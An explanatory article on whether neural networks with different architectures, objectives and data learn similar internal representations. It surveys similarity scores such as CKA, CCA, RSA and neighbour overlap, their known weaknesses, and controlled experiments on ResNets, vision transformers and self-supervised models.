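# Representational convergence across neural network architectures and training methods

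## What it means for two networks to learn the same representation

Representational convergence is the tendency of neural networks that differ in design, training or data to encode their inputs in similar ways. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through successive layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between those units (the weights) until the outputs are good enough. Two networks often seem to end up with the same internal workings, although nothing in that process obviously forces them to. Researchers have called this pattern convergent learning, universality and representational alignment, among other names.

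Whether networks learn the same representation affects how far findings about one network apply to others. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced how InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs, detects a dog head by combining features such as eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Engineers designed InceptionV1's architecture, and such findings might not hold for a network with a different architecture, or for one designed by an automated search or an AI system. If the same internal parts form in every network, Olah and colleagues suggest, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it to study many models. If they mostly do not, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these do not change. There may also be a middle case, in which some findings transfer and others have to be worked out again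 for each model.

### One photograph, layer by layer

An image classifier receives a photograph of a dog as a grid of pixel values. Each unit in the first layer combines some of those values into one number, its activation. The next layer does the same with the first layer's activations, and this continues to the final layer, which gives a score to every possible label. In InceptionV1, the early layers contain units that respond to edges and curves, and later layers contain units that respond to floppy ears or wheels.

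The network's representation of the dog photograph at a given layer is the list of activations that layer produces for it. This list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, puts the vectors for N photographs and a layer of D units into an N × D matrix, with one row per photograph and one column per unit.

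Two networks can also differ in architecture, training objective and modality. The architecture is the kinds of layers in a network, their sizes and their connections. The training objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. For a classifier this is usually the error in predicting labels, but a network can also train without labels, for instance by learning to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph. The modality is the kind of data a network receives, such as images or text. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog on a beach" can describe the same scene in different modalities.

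### Why activations do not line up unit by unit

The obvious way to compare two networks would be to show both the same photograph and compare the activations number by number. This fails even in very easy cases. Suppose a layer has only two units, and three networks give these activations:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | (1.6, 3.8) |
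| Wolf | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (0.2, 3.6) |
| Lorry | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (−2.4, 1.8) |

Networks A, B and C arrange the photographs identically and differ only in their coordinates. The first unit is most active for the dog in A and for the lorry in B, because B is A with its two units swapped. C is A rotated by about 53 degrees, so each of its units mixes both of A's. In all three networks, the dog is 1.41 from the wolf and 4.47 from the lorry, and the wolf is 3.16 from the lorry.

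Such changes need not affect a network's outputs. If two units are swapped, the outputs stay exactly the same as long as the next layer's weights are swapped to match. Because that layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, its weights can also be adjusted to compensate for a rotation. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that without such an adjustment, feeding one network's activations straight into another would fail even if the two differed only in the order of their units.

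Random starting weights also give a reason to expect arbitrary rotations in practice. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that when the distribution of those weights favours no direction, applying a fixed rotation to the activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged. Arbitrarily stretching the space would change that distribution. Rotations also preserve every distance between examples, which is why many comparison methods ignore them. Ignoring them is still a choice, and Klabunde and colleagues give the counterexample of word representations whose axes carry meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", where a rotation would destroy the property of interest.

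### Five things that "the same" can mean

If we ignore differences in coordinates, two networks that both label the dog correctly may still be similar to different degrees. They may hold the same information, place the same inputs near one another, keep the same distances between inputs, contain the same features, or use those features in the same computation. These claims run roughly from weakest to strongest.

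**Same information.** Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give an exact definition. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X hold the same information when

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. In words, anyone who already has one representation learns nothing more about the photograph from the other. Putting a label Y in place of X restricts the question to one task. Agreement on a fine-grained task guarantees agreement on any coarser one: networks with the same information about breed have the same information about whether there is a dog at all, but the reverse does not follow.

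The trouble with this sense is that it ignores form. A reversible scrambling of the pixels holds all the information in the photograph, and nobody would call it a similar way of seeing a dog. Almudévar and Ortega therefore also work with usable information, which depends on a family V of permitted decoders (programs that predict Y from the representation):

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

The first term is the lowest prediction error that a decoder in V can reach without access to Z, and the second is the lowest it can reach with Z. Two representations can differ under a linear decoder, which only takes weighted sums, but be equivalent under a more flexible one, so a claim that they share information is incomplete without specifying the decoder. For example, the output of the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder cannot extract it.

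Two networks have the **same neighbours** if, for each photograph, both give the same list of the k others whose vectors lie closest. For instance, both might put other dogs and then the wolf next to our dog. The distances to those neighbours can differ between the networks.

Under one definition, two networks have learned the same representation if the distances between inputs are the same in both. Suppose one network places a wolf, a cat and a lorry at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a dog, and another places them at 1, 4 and 9. The dog's k nearest neighbours are the same in both networks for every k, but the distances differ. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, formalise this as a hierarchy. The full set of distances determines their order from shortest to longest, which determines how the other inputs rank by distance from each input, which in turn determines the neighbour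 lists. The lists don't determine the distances, so two networks can pass the neighbour test and fail the distance test.

**Same features.** A feature is a direction or unit in a representation that responds to one recognisable property, such as a floppy ear. If the distances between inputs were exactly the same in two networks, a rotation or reflection (with a shift of origin) would map one set of points onto the other, and each direction in one network would have a counterpart in the other. In real networks the distances match only partly, so a feature in one network may have no counterpart in the other.

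*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a small network learned to make two separate yes-or-no judgements about its input, one simple (linear) and one complex (highly nonlinear). It made both perfectly on new examples. In the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variation in activations and the complex one for around 5%. When the researchers compared pairwise distances between networks, this network looked very different from one trained on the complex judgement alone and very similar to one trained on the simple judgement alone, even though the latter lacked the complex feature.

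Correlation can also mislead by making two different features look like one. Olah and colleagues imagine a detector of fur texture in one network and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies in another. Both would be active on many of the same photographs, but a furry rug would activate only the fur detector.

**Same computation.** Two networks can share a feature but compute it and use it differently. In InceptionV1, the dog-head detector sits at the end of a circuit, a set of connected features and weights that carries out an identifiable step. One pathway handles heads facing left and a mirrored pathway handles heads facing right. Each suppresses the other over three layers, and a later unit responds to either. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised by this, because a network could much more easily detect a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. A network that did so would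 also have a "dog head" unit, and the two units might be hard to tell apart on ordinary photographs.

Finding a feature does not show that later layers use it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, separates three notions of representation that researchers often conflate: a state that carries information, a state that carries it in a usable form, and a state that the system actually uses. Training a linear decoder on activations, or correlating two systems' pairwise distances, can establish usability at most. To show use, a researcher has to show that the state causally affects later processing, for example by changing it and observing the output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tries to connect representations and circuits formally. It treats a representation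 as a compressed version of a circuit that keeps the circuit's cause-and-effect relations but reduces them to a single chain of layers. This makes circuits easier to compare but loses detail.

Evidence that two networks share a representation in a weaker sense does not establish that they share one in a stronger sense. Finding "dog" with a decoder in both networks does not show that a circuit diagram drawn for one would be right for the other. A stronger sense also does not always imply the weaker ones. The implication can be proved for neighbours and distances, which Shi and colleagues' ordering covers, but elsewhere it can fail in both directions. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks simple enough to solve on paper. They found similar representations in networks that compute different functions, and dissimilar representations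 in networks that compute the same one. Lampinen and colleagues use the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation is correct even though the encrypted numbers look nothing like the originals.

Matching outputs are even weaker evidence that two networks have learned the same representation. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) compares such networks to quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by quite different steps.

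### Snowflakes, Anna Karenina and Plato

Bansal and colleagues describe two extremes, which they call cartoons, for how much successful networks might share. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network is good in its own way. Two networks with the same architecture, data and task, but different random starting weights, could end up with incompatible internal representations, and changing the architecture or objective would make them differ more. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks arrive at roughly the same internal representations.

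The Anna Karenina scenario makes two testable predictions. The early layers of one successful network should work inside another with little loss in performance, even if the two were trained differently. A better network should also have better versions of the same representations, so inserting its early layers into a weaker network should improve the weaker one. Bansal and colleagues tested both predictions by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, mostly using networks of the same architecture. Their results fit the Anna Karenina scenario much better than the snowflakes scenario.

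The scenario leaves open what the successful networks have converged on. It could be anything that works, including a shortcut that happens to suit the images everyone trains on. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities" are converging toward "a shared statistical model of reality". They mean a representation of the joint distribution of the events that generate the data, which describes which events occur together and how often. The hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The dog on the beach is the real thing, and the photograph and the caption are two of its shadows. A vision model is trained only on photographs and a language model only on text, but the same world produced both, so a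 good enough model of either should recover the same structure.

So the hypothesis adds that networks converge towards a representation that reflects the world, and that similarity should increase as models get larger and train on more data and more varied tasks. Shi and colleagues place it at the top of their ordering because the idealised learners in Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument agree on all distances. The main evidence for it, however, compares neighbour lists, which are near the bottom. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) defends a weaker version, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other.

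Huh and colleagues note that two models cannot converge fully if their data contain different information. For example, no caption conveys everything about watching a solar eclipse, and a photograph cannot easily convey a belief in free speech. They add that a system built for one narrow task may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They also concede that some of the similarity may come from the people who build the models, who often aim for human-like reasoning and favour designs that suit the available hardware. If that accounts for much of the convergence, a network that people did not design would be less likely to share it.

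## How similarity scores are computed and what they miss

Studies of convergence usually express the similarity of two representations as a single number. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Measures* that there are over 100 methods for computing it. Different methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of networks. Five of them matter most for the debate over convergence.

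All similarity scores start from the activations of two networks on the same N inputs. These activations form two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The matrices can have different numbers of columns. For most scores, the researcher then centres each column by subtracting the unit's average activation.

### Five scores, step by step

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds a weighted sum of the units in the first network, and another in the second, whose values across the N inputs correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then finds another pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, which gives ρ₂, and continues until the smaller layer has no uncorrelated weighted sums left. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares.

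CCA counts every direction equally, including those along which activations barely vary and which may be mostly noise. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) proposed singular vector CCA, which removes these minor directions first. It finds each layer's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, keeps enough to account for, say, 99% of the variation, and runs CCA on those. A later variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity.

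**Linear CKA** (centered kernel alignment) first compares the inputs with one another inside each network. For every pair of inputs, it takes the dot product of their centred activation vectors, which is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. This gives an N × N table for each network. CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the sizes of the tables, so that the score lies between 0 and 1. In terms of the activations,

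CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A variant called RBF CKA replaces the dot product with a quantity that fades with distance. If it fades quickly, the score depends mostly on inputs that are close together.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. Wu and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which compares only how the distances rank. Other researchers use Pearson's, which also depends on how large the distances are.

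**Procrustes distance** rotates or reflects one set of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, scale both sets to the same overall size first. The squared distance is

d²(X, Y) = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Unlike the other scores, it is 0 when the representations match perfectly.

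**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap**, the score behind the main evidence for the platonic hypothesis, compares each input's neighbour lists in the two networks, Nₖˣ(i) and Nₖʸ(i). It is the average share of the k neighbours that appear on both lists:

overlap(X, Y) = (1 / Nk) · Σᵢ |Nₖˣ(i) ∩ Nₖʸ(i)|.

Even unrelated representations share a few neighbours by chance, so a raw overlap means little without a baseline.

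### What each score ignores

The scores differ mainly in their invariances, the changes to a representation that leave the score the same.

| Score | Rotation, reflection or swapped units | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map | Changing distances but not their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Responds |
| SVCCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores if the same directions survive the cut | Responds |
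| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Responds | Responds |
| RSA (Spearman) | Ignores | Ignores | Responds | Ignores |
| Procrustes (after scaling) | Ignores | Ignores | Responds | Responds |
| Neighbour overlap | Ignores | Ignores | Responds | Ignores |

A reasonable argument for CCA's broad invariance is that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, even one that stretches some directions and squashes others, just as they can undo a rotation. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al.), which brought CKA into this field, gives two arguments against this invariance.

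A similarity score that doesn't change when a layer's activations go through an invertible linear map is provably useless if the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With three photographs and three units, for instance, such a map can carry almost any arrangement of the photographs onto any other, so the score is the same for almost every pair of networks. Some convolutional networks (image networks that apply the same small filters across the whole picture) have layers with more units than there are training examples.

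The other argument is that the amount a representation is stretched in each direction carries information. Networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, and the distances between inputs depend mostly on those. CCA ignores the stretching, so it would give the same score to two networks that agree only on the large components and to two that agree only on the small ones.

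### Two examples with four inputs

CKA and neighbour overlap can differ widely even for four inputs on a line. If each network has a single unit, each input's representation is one number, and linear CKA equals the squared correlation between the two networks' lists of numbers.

Suppose one network places the inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 100, and the other places them at 0, 3, 2 and 100. Centring gives (−26, −25, −23, 74) and (−26.25, −23.25, −24.25, 73.75), so

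CKA = 7,279² / (7,306 × 7,256.75) ≈ 0.999.

The networks are almost identical by this score, but the first input's nearest neighbour is the second input in one network and the third in the other. Only the third input has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap for k = 1 is 0.25. CKA is high because both networks place the fourth input far from everything else. Without it, CKA for the other three inputs is 0.25. RSA with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, gives 0.77 for the full set.

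Suppose one network places the inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and the other places them at the squares of those numbers, 0, 1, 9 and 49. The distances between inputs change but stay in the same order, so RSA is 1. Every input keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap is also 1. Linear CKA is about 0.94 because the points do not quite fall on a straight line when one set of positions is plotted against the other.

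The loss is small here, but it can be much larger. Shi and colleagues construct an order-preserving distortion that leaves every neighbour list unchanged but brings CKA close to zero when the inputs vary along few directions relative to the number of inputs. So a study can find high neighbour overlap and low CKA, or the reverse, without having made a mistake.

### Matching layers across networks

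CKA became popular largely because of a test by Kornblith and colleagues. They reasoned that if two networks differ only in their random starting weights, each layer in one should be more similar to its counterpart in the other than to any other layer. They trained ten convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often the matching layer scored highest under each similarity measure.

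Linear CKA identified the matching layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression, which predicts one layer's activations from the other's, was right 45.4% of the time. CCA's accuracy was 1.4% when averaging the correlations and 10.6% when averaging their squares. The corresponding figures for SVCCA were 9.9% and 15.1%, and PWCCA's accuracy was 11.1%. With about ten layers to choose from, a random guess would be right roughly a tenth of the time, so the CCA methods did little or no better than guessing.

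The gap was not this large everywhere. On transformers, the architecture behind most language models, every score passed the test to some degree.

The test also relies on the assumption that matching layers resemble each other, which is part of what convergence researchers are trying to establish. This isn't entirely circular, since CKA could hardly have matched the layers so reliably if they had nothing in common. But the test shows only that CKA ranks the right layer first, not how much two networks share when their CKA is 0.8, or whether what they share came from training or from the architecture.

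Kornblith and colleagues also found some independent support for CKA. When they made a network eight times deeper, CKA indicated that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They trained a simple classifier on each layer, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, as CKA had suggested.

### Outliers and harmless shifts

An outlier shared by both networks raised CKA in the first four-input example, but an outlier in only one network lowers it. If both networks place the inputs at 0, 1, 3 and 7, moving the third input to 100 in one network reduces linear CKA from 1 to about 0.01, even though the other three inputs haven't moved.

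Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this. Take a layer's activations, make a copy, and shift some of the inputs in the copy by the same amount in one direction. As the shift grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / E‖x‖²) · √d.

ρ is the share of inputs in the smaller group (shifted or unshifted), m is that group's average activation vector in the original, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the vectors, and d is the effective number of dimensions. For one outlier among 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 0.0001, and the other two are usually too small to offset it.

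Such a shift need not affect what the network does, because the next layer can give that direction no weight. Davari and colleagues showed this in a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. In the last layer before the output, they shifted the activations for a whole class of images in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes. CKA soon fell to nearly 0, even though a single linear classifier could sort both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Shifting one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but the shift had to be much larger. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) also finds that CKA falls under shifts that keep the classes separable, and proposes an alternative score that stays stable.

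Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce whatever CKA values they chose. They began with a network that was 85.9% accurate and retrained it to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. They could make all the layers look alike or look as different as possible, and accuracy stayed at 85.4% or above. They also made the grid of CKA values between layers resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot.

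Nobody trains networks this way in practice, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of these shifts may never arise in many applications. But outliers also affect CKA in ordinary networks. Researchers had noticed that the later layers of very large networks form a block with high CKA, and in 2022 Nguyen and colleagues traced the block to a few dominant data points.

Davari and colleagues advise the most caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled. They are referring to downloaded pretrained models, but the same concern would apply to a network designed by an automated search.

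### Changes that matter but barely register

CKA can also stay high when a representation has lost something important. Ding and colleagues tested this using BERT, a family of language models. They argued that a good score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and not to other changes.

The first test compared BERT networks that differed only in their random seed. Under PWCCA, the seventh layers of two such networks were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA did much better, and Procrustes could distinguish layers that were at least four or five layers apart.

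The results reversed when Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They measured how many they had to delete before the representation differed more from the original than that of a network with another seed did. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It was 80% accurate on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

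| Score | Share of components deleted before the score registers a difference | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA showed a difference only after most of the information that the probe needed was gone. This is because CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so the few largest components dominate the score. CCA has the opposite flaw, since it treats the smallest component like the largest, and Procrustes lies between the two.

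Kornblith and colleagues found that, in the layer just before the output, their CIFAR-10 networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Two trained networks could therefore have a high CKA because they match in those dimensions, yet differ in every finer feature.

Ding and colleagues then measured how well each score tracked differences in performance across large collections of networks. CKA did best when the representations came from layers at different depths, and PWCCA did best when they differed in which components had been deleted. Procrustes was always close to the best score on these tests. But on a harder set, where BERT networks differed in both their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds and the task was to predict accuracy on unusual sentences, no score reached a rank correlation of 0.25.

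### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks can also look alike because they received the same inputs. Two nearly identical photographs will usually produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, trained or not. CKA and RSA compare patterns of similarity among inputs, so this raises the networks' similarity scores.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two useless versions of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, by adding random noise to all its weights. The CKA between the first layers of these two networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between those of the original and a version they had trained further on CIFAR-10.

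To correct for this, they compute the table of similarities among the raw images, fit it to each network's own similarity table by regression, and subtract the part it explains. They then compute CKA on what is left. The scrambled pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, with the trained pair higher, as one would expect.

They also tested whether CKA could tell trained pairs from random ones. Each trained pair consisted of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and one of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA scored all 50 pairs significantly above random networks. Ordinary CKA did so for 28% or for none, depending on how the researchers randomised the networks. In the last four blocks, both versions failed almost completely. This may reflect a real difference between the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks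 rather than a fault in the scores, because later layers are more specialised.

If two networks both preserve the similarities among pixels, their representations really are similar, but that isn't evidence that training makes networks converge. Similarity inherited from the inputs is the biggest problem in early layers, where claims of similarity also tend to be strongest. For example, Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to show that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, have similar early layers. They also checked untrained networks and found much lower similarity, so their result is probably not just an effect of the inputs. Studies without such a baseline are much harder to interpret.

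### No score wins throughout

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of similarity scores so far. It runs 24 scores through six tests on 14 architectures and seven datasets, covering images, language and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two tests check whether a score tracks differences in networks' accuracy or individual predictions. Three check whether it can separate groups of networks that were trained differently: on correct or random labels, with or without a shortcut that gives the answer away, and with different amounts of altered data. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

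No score did best on all three types of data. CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first on images. It is closely related to neighbour overlap, and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear on either list. Procrustes was consistently in the top half.

A score could also do well on one test and badly on another. On BERT, CKA tracked differences in predictions fairly well (a correlation of 0.48) but not differences in accuracy (−0.06). Scaling the activations to a standard size before comparing them also affected the results. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in this step scored 0.49 and 0.86 at distinguishing BERT networks by how random their training labels were.

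Newer scores have improved some of these results. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) compares several layers at once. The method turns each layer's table of similarities into the probabilities of a random walk from input to input, multiplies the chosen layers' tables together, and computes CKA on the products. On BERT, this raised the correlation with differences in accuracy from −0.06 to 0.43. On one part of Ding and colleagues' hard set, the correlation reached 0.41, compared with 0.24 for the best earlier score. But on ResNet-18 the method did worse than ordinary CKA (0.17 against 0.36), and its results on graphs were mixed.

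The choice of score doesn't always change a study's conclusion. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how consistent the similarity between models is across datasets, using both linear CKA and RSA. The two sets of results were only moderately correlated, but both indicated that the training objective influenced this consistency most.

*ReSi* compares networks of the same architecture with each other, which further limits its use for studying convergence. Wu and colleagues compared different architectures. They tested how well each score separated 35 image models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. They measured separation as the difference between the average similarity within families and the average between families, divided by the typical spread. RSA reached 3.95, a method that matches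 individual units 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and unrestricted linear prediction 2.02. They did not test CKA.

More permissive scores thus make different architectures look more alike, so whether a study finds convergence between families depends partly on how permissive its score is. This ranking does not show that RSA is the best score for studying convergence, because the test assumes that models from the same family should cluster together, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If networks from different families had in fact converged, a score that correctly detected it would do badly on this test.

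## Controlled experiments that change one design choice at a time

Models from different families usually differ in architecture, training data and objective, so comparing them cannot show which of these made their representations similar or different. Some researchers instead train networks that differ in one design choice, keep the rest as fixed as they can, and compute similarity scores for their representations. Most of this work uses image networks. Comparisons of language models are newer and less tightly controlled.

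### Random starts, width and depth

The smallest possible change is to the random starting weights. Comparing runs that differ only in these weights provides a baseline, because a difference between two designs is little evidence that the design matters unless it exceeds the difference between two runs of the same design.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) studied ResNets, which are convolutional networks with skip connections that add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. They trained networks of 32 to 164 layers at a fixed width, and networks of 14 to 38 layers at up to ten times that width. They trained each configuration from ten random initializations and compared the layers using linear CKA.

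For a 38-layer network of standard width, comparing the layers of two runs with different random starts gave nearly the same pattern of CKA scores as comparing the layers of one network with each other. In wider or deeper networks, a long stretch of later layers had very high CKA with one another, which Nguyen and colleagues call the block structure. Across runs of the same design, layers outside the block structure were still somewhat similar, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. When they compared wide networks with deep ones of similar accuracy, layers outside the block structure again matched layers at the same proportional depth in the other network, while layers inside it were unique to each network.

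This seems to contradict the earlier finding by Kornblith and colleagues that agreement between runs rises with width. Training set size helps reconcile the two results. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same networks on less data, the block also appeared in narrower ones, so it depends on a network's size relative to its data.

The low scores inside the block are also less informative than they seem, because a single direction accounts for most of the variation in those layers. CKA therefore mostly measures whether two networks share that direction, which comes from a few dominant data points. The layers in the block also contribute little. Probes trained on successive layers barely improved within it, and deleting some of its layers had little effect on accuracy.

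Width and depth did affect the outputs. On CIFAR-10, 100 wide networks and 100 deep ones had the same average accuracy but tended to get different images wrong, by much more than chance would explain. On ImageNet, their accuracy differed significantly on 419 of 1,000 classes, but the gaps were small. Wide networks were more accurate on buildings and geological formations (74.9% to 74.6%), and deep networks on consumer goods (72.4% to 72.1%). *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) found a larger difference between wide and narrow networks on new tasks. Classifiers trained on the wide networks' features did substantially better, even when the networks were equally accurate on the original task.

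### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring parts of an image. In a vision transformer (ViT), a mechanism called attention lets every patch of the image draw on every other patch from the first layer onwards. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNets with ViTs, most of them trained on the same large image collection, JFT-300M.

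The lower half of the ResNet's layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half matched roughly the next third, so the ViT needed fewer layers to reach a similar representation. The last third of the ViT did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet. Raghu and colleagues think this is because those layers mainly work on a special token, absent from ResNets, that collects information for the final label.

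They also tested whether attention's wider reach explains why the early layers of ViTs and ResNets differ. A ViT layer has several attention heads, and each combines image patches in its own pattern. In the first block, the heads that combined nearby patches were the most similar to the ResNet's early layers, and similarity fell steadily as the heads combined more distant patches.

The amount of training data changed this result. After training on JFT-300M, the larger ViTs had attention heads in their early layers that attended locally. After training on ImageNet alone, they had no such heads and were much less accurate. More data moved the transformers towards the local processing that is built into convolutional networks. This fits the platonic hypothesis, but only for one property of the early layers.

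The layers within a ViT resemble each other much more than the layers within a ResNet do, and Raghu and colleagues suspected that skip connections were the reason. They trained ViTs without the skip connections in one block. The layers before that block then had very little similarity to the layers after it, and accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. This is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of two whole architectures, because everything else in the network stayed the same.

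*Norm or Direction?* (2026) compares two more recent vision architectures. VMamba processes image patches with a state-space model (a kind of recurrent network), and MambaOut is a related design without that component. CKA between the two was also high in the early stages and low in the final one. However, CKA is least reliable in the early stages, where two networks can have similar representations simply because they process the same images.

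### Training with and without labels

In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) kept the architecture fixed and changed the training objective. They trained six ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, three with labels and three with SimCLR, a label-free method that trains a network to produce similar vectors for altered copies of the same picture and different vectors for different pictures.

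ResNets can be compared by what each block adds to its input or by the running total after the addition. Beyond the earliest layers, the two objectives led to quite different additions, but the running totals stayed similar through the middle of the network. Grigg and colleagues describe this as learning similar representations by dissimilar means.

In the last group of blocks, the running totals of the two kinds of network diverged quickly. The supervised networks moved sharply towards one cluster per class. Only the SimCLR networks became increasingly insensitive to the alterations. Even so, a linear classifier could separate the classes better with depth in both. The late layers fit the training objective, and the similarities between the two kinds of network are mostly in earlier layers.

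However, the networks differed in more than their training objective. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes through the data with strong alterations to the images, while the supervised networks trained for 300 passes with milder alterations. Some of the late divergence could come from this difference in alterations rather than the labels.

Networks can make similar mistakes even when their representations diverge. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos et al., 2020) found that supervised and self-supervised convolutional networks made similar errors on individual images and relied on texture in the same way.

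*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) varies the objective in a more artificial setting, where the right answer is known. Its networks learned to answer different geometric questions about cities, such as the distance or the angle between them. For every task but one, the cities' coordinates could eventually be read from the activations almost perfectly. The shape of the representation still depended on the task. It was thread-like for distances, a curved sheet for angles, and separate regional clusters for compass directions. These shapes formed early and hardly changed as accuracy kept improving.

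### Does similarity carry over to other images?

Two networks may be similar on one kind of image and dissimilar on another. For example, model A may be closer to model B than to model C on photographs of pets but not on tissue scans. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* examines this with 64 pretrained vision models and 23 datasets, which range from ordinary photographs to satellite and medical images.

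For each dataset, the researchers computed linear CKA between every pair of models, which gave 2,016 scores. They then correlated the scores for each pair of datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' relative similarities carried over perfectly from one dataset to the other. The correlations averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the relative similarities carried over fairly well, but better for some pairs of datasets than others.

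The researchers then split the models by training objective into 30 supervised models, 20 self-supervised models and 14 trained to match images with text. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent across datasets, and similarities between supervised and image-text models were the least consistent. Architecture made little difference. Similarities among convolutional networks were about as consistent as those among transformers, and similarities between the two types were only slightly less consistent. Model size had a smaller effect than the objective.

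The image-text models were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture or training data, but the self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities. Their higher consistency may be partly statistical, because correlations tend to be higher when scores are widely spread, and the researchers note that self-supervised objectives vary a lot.

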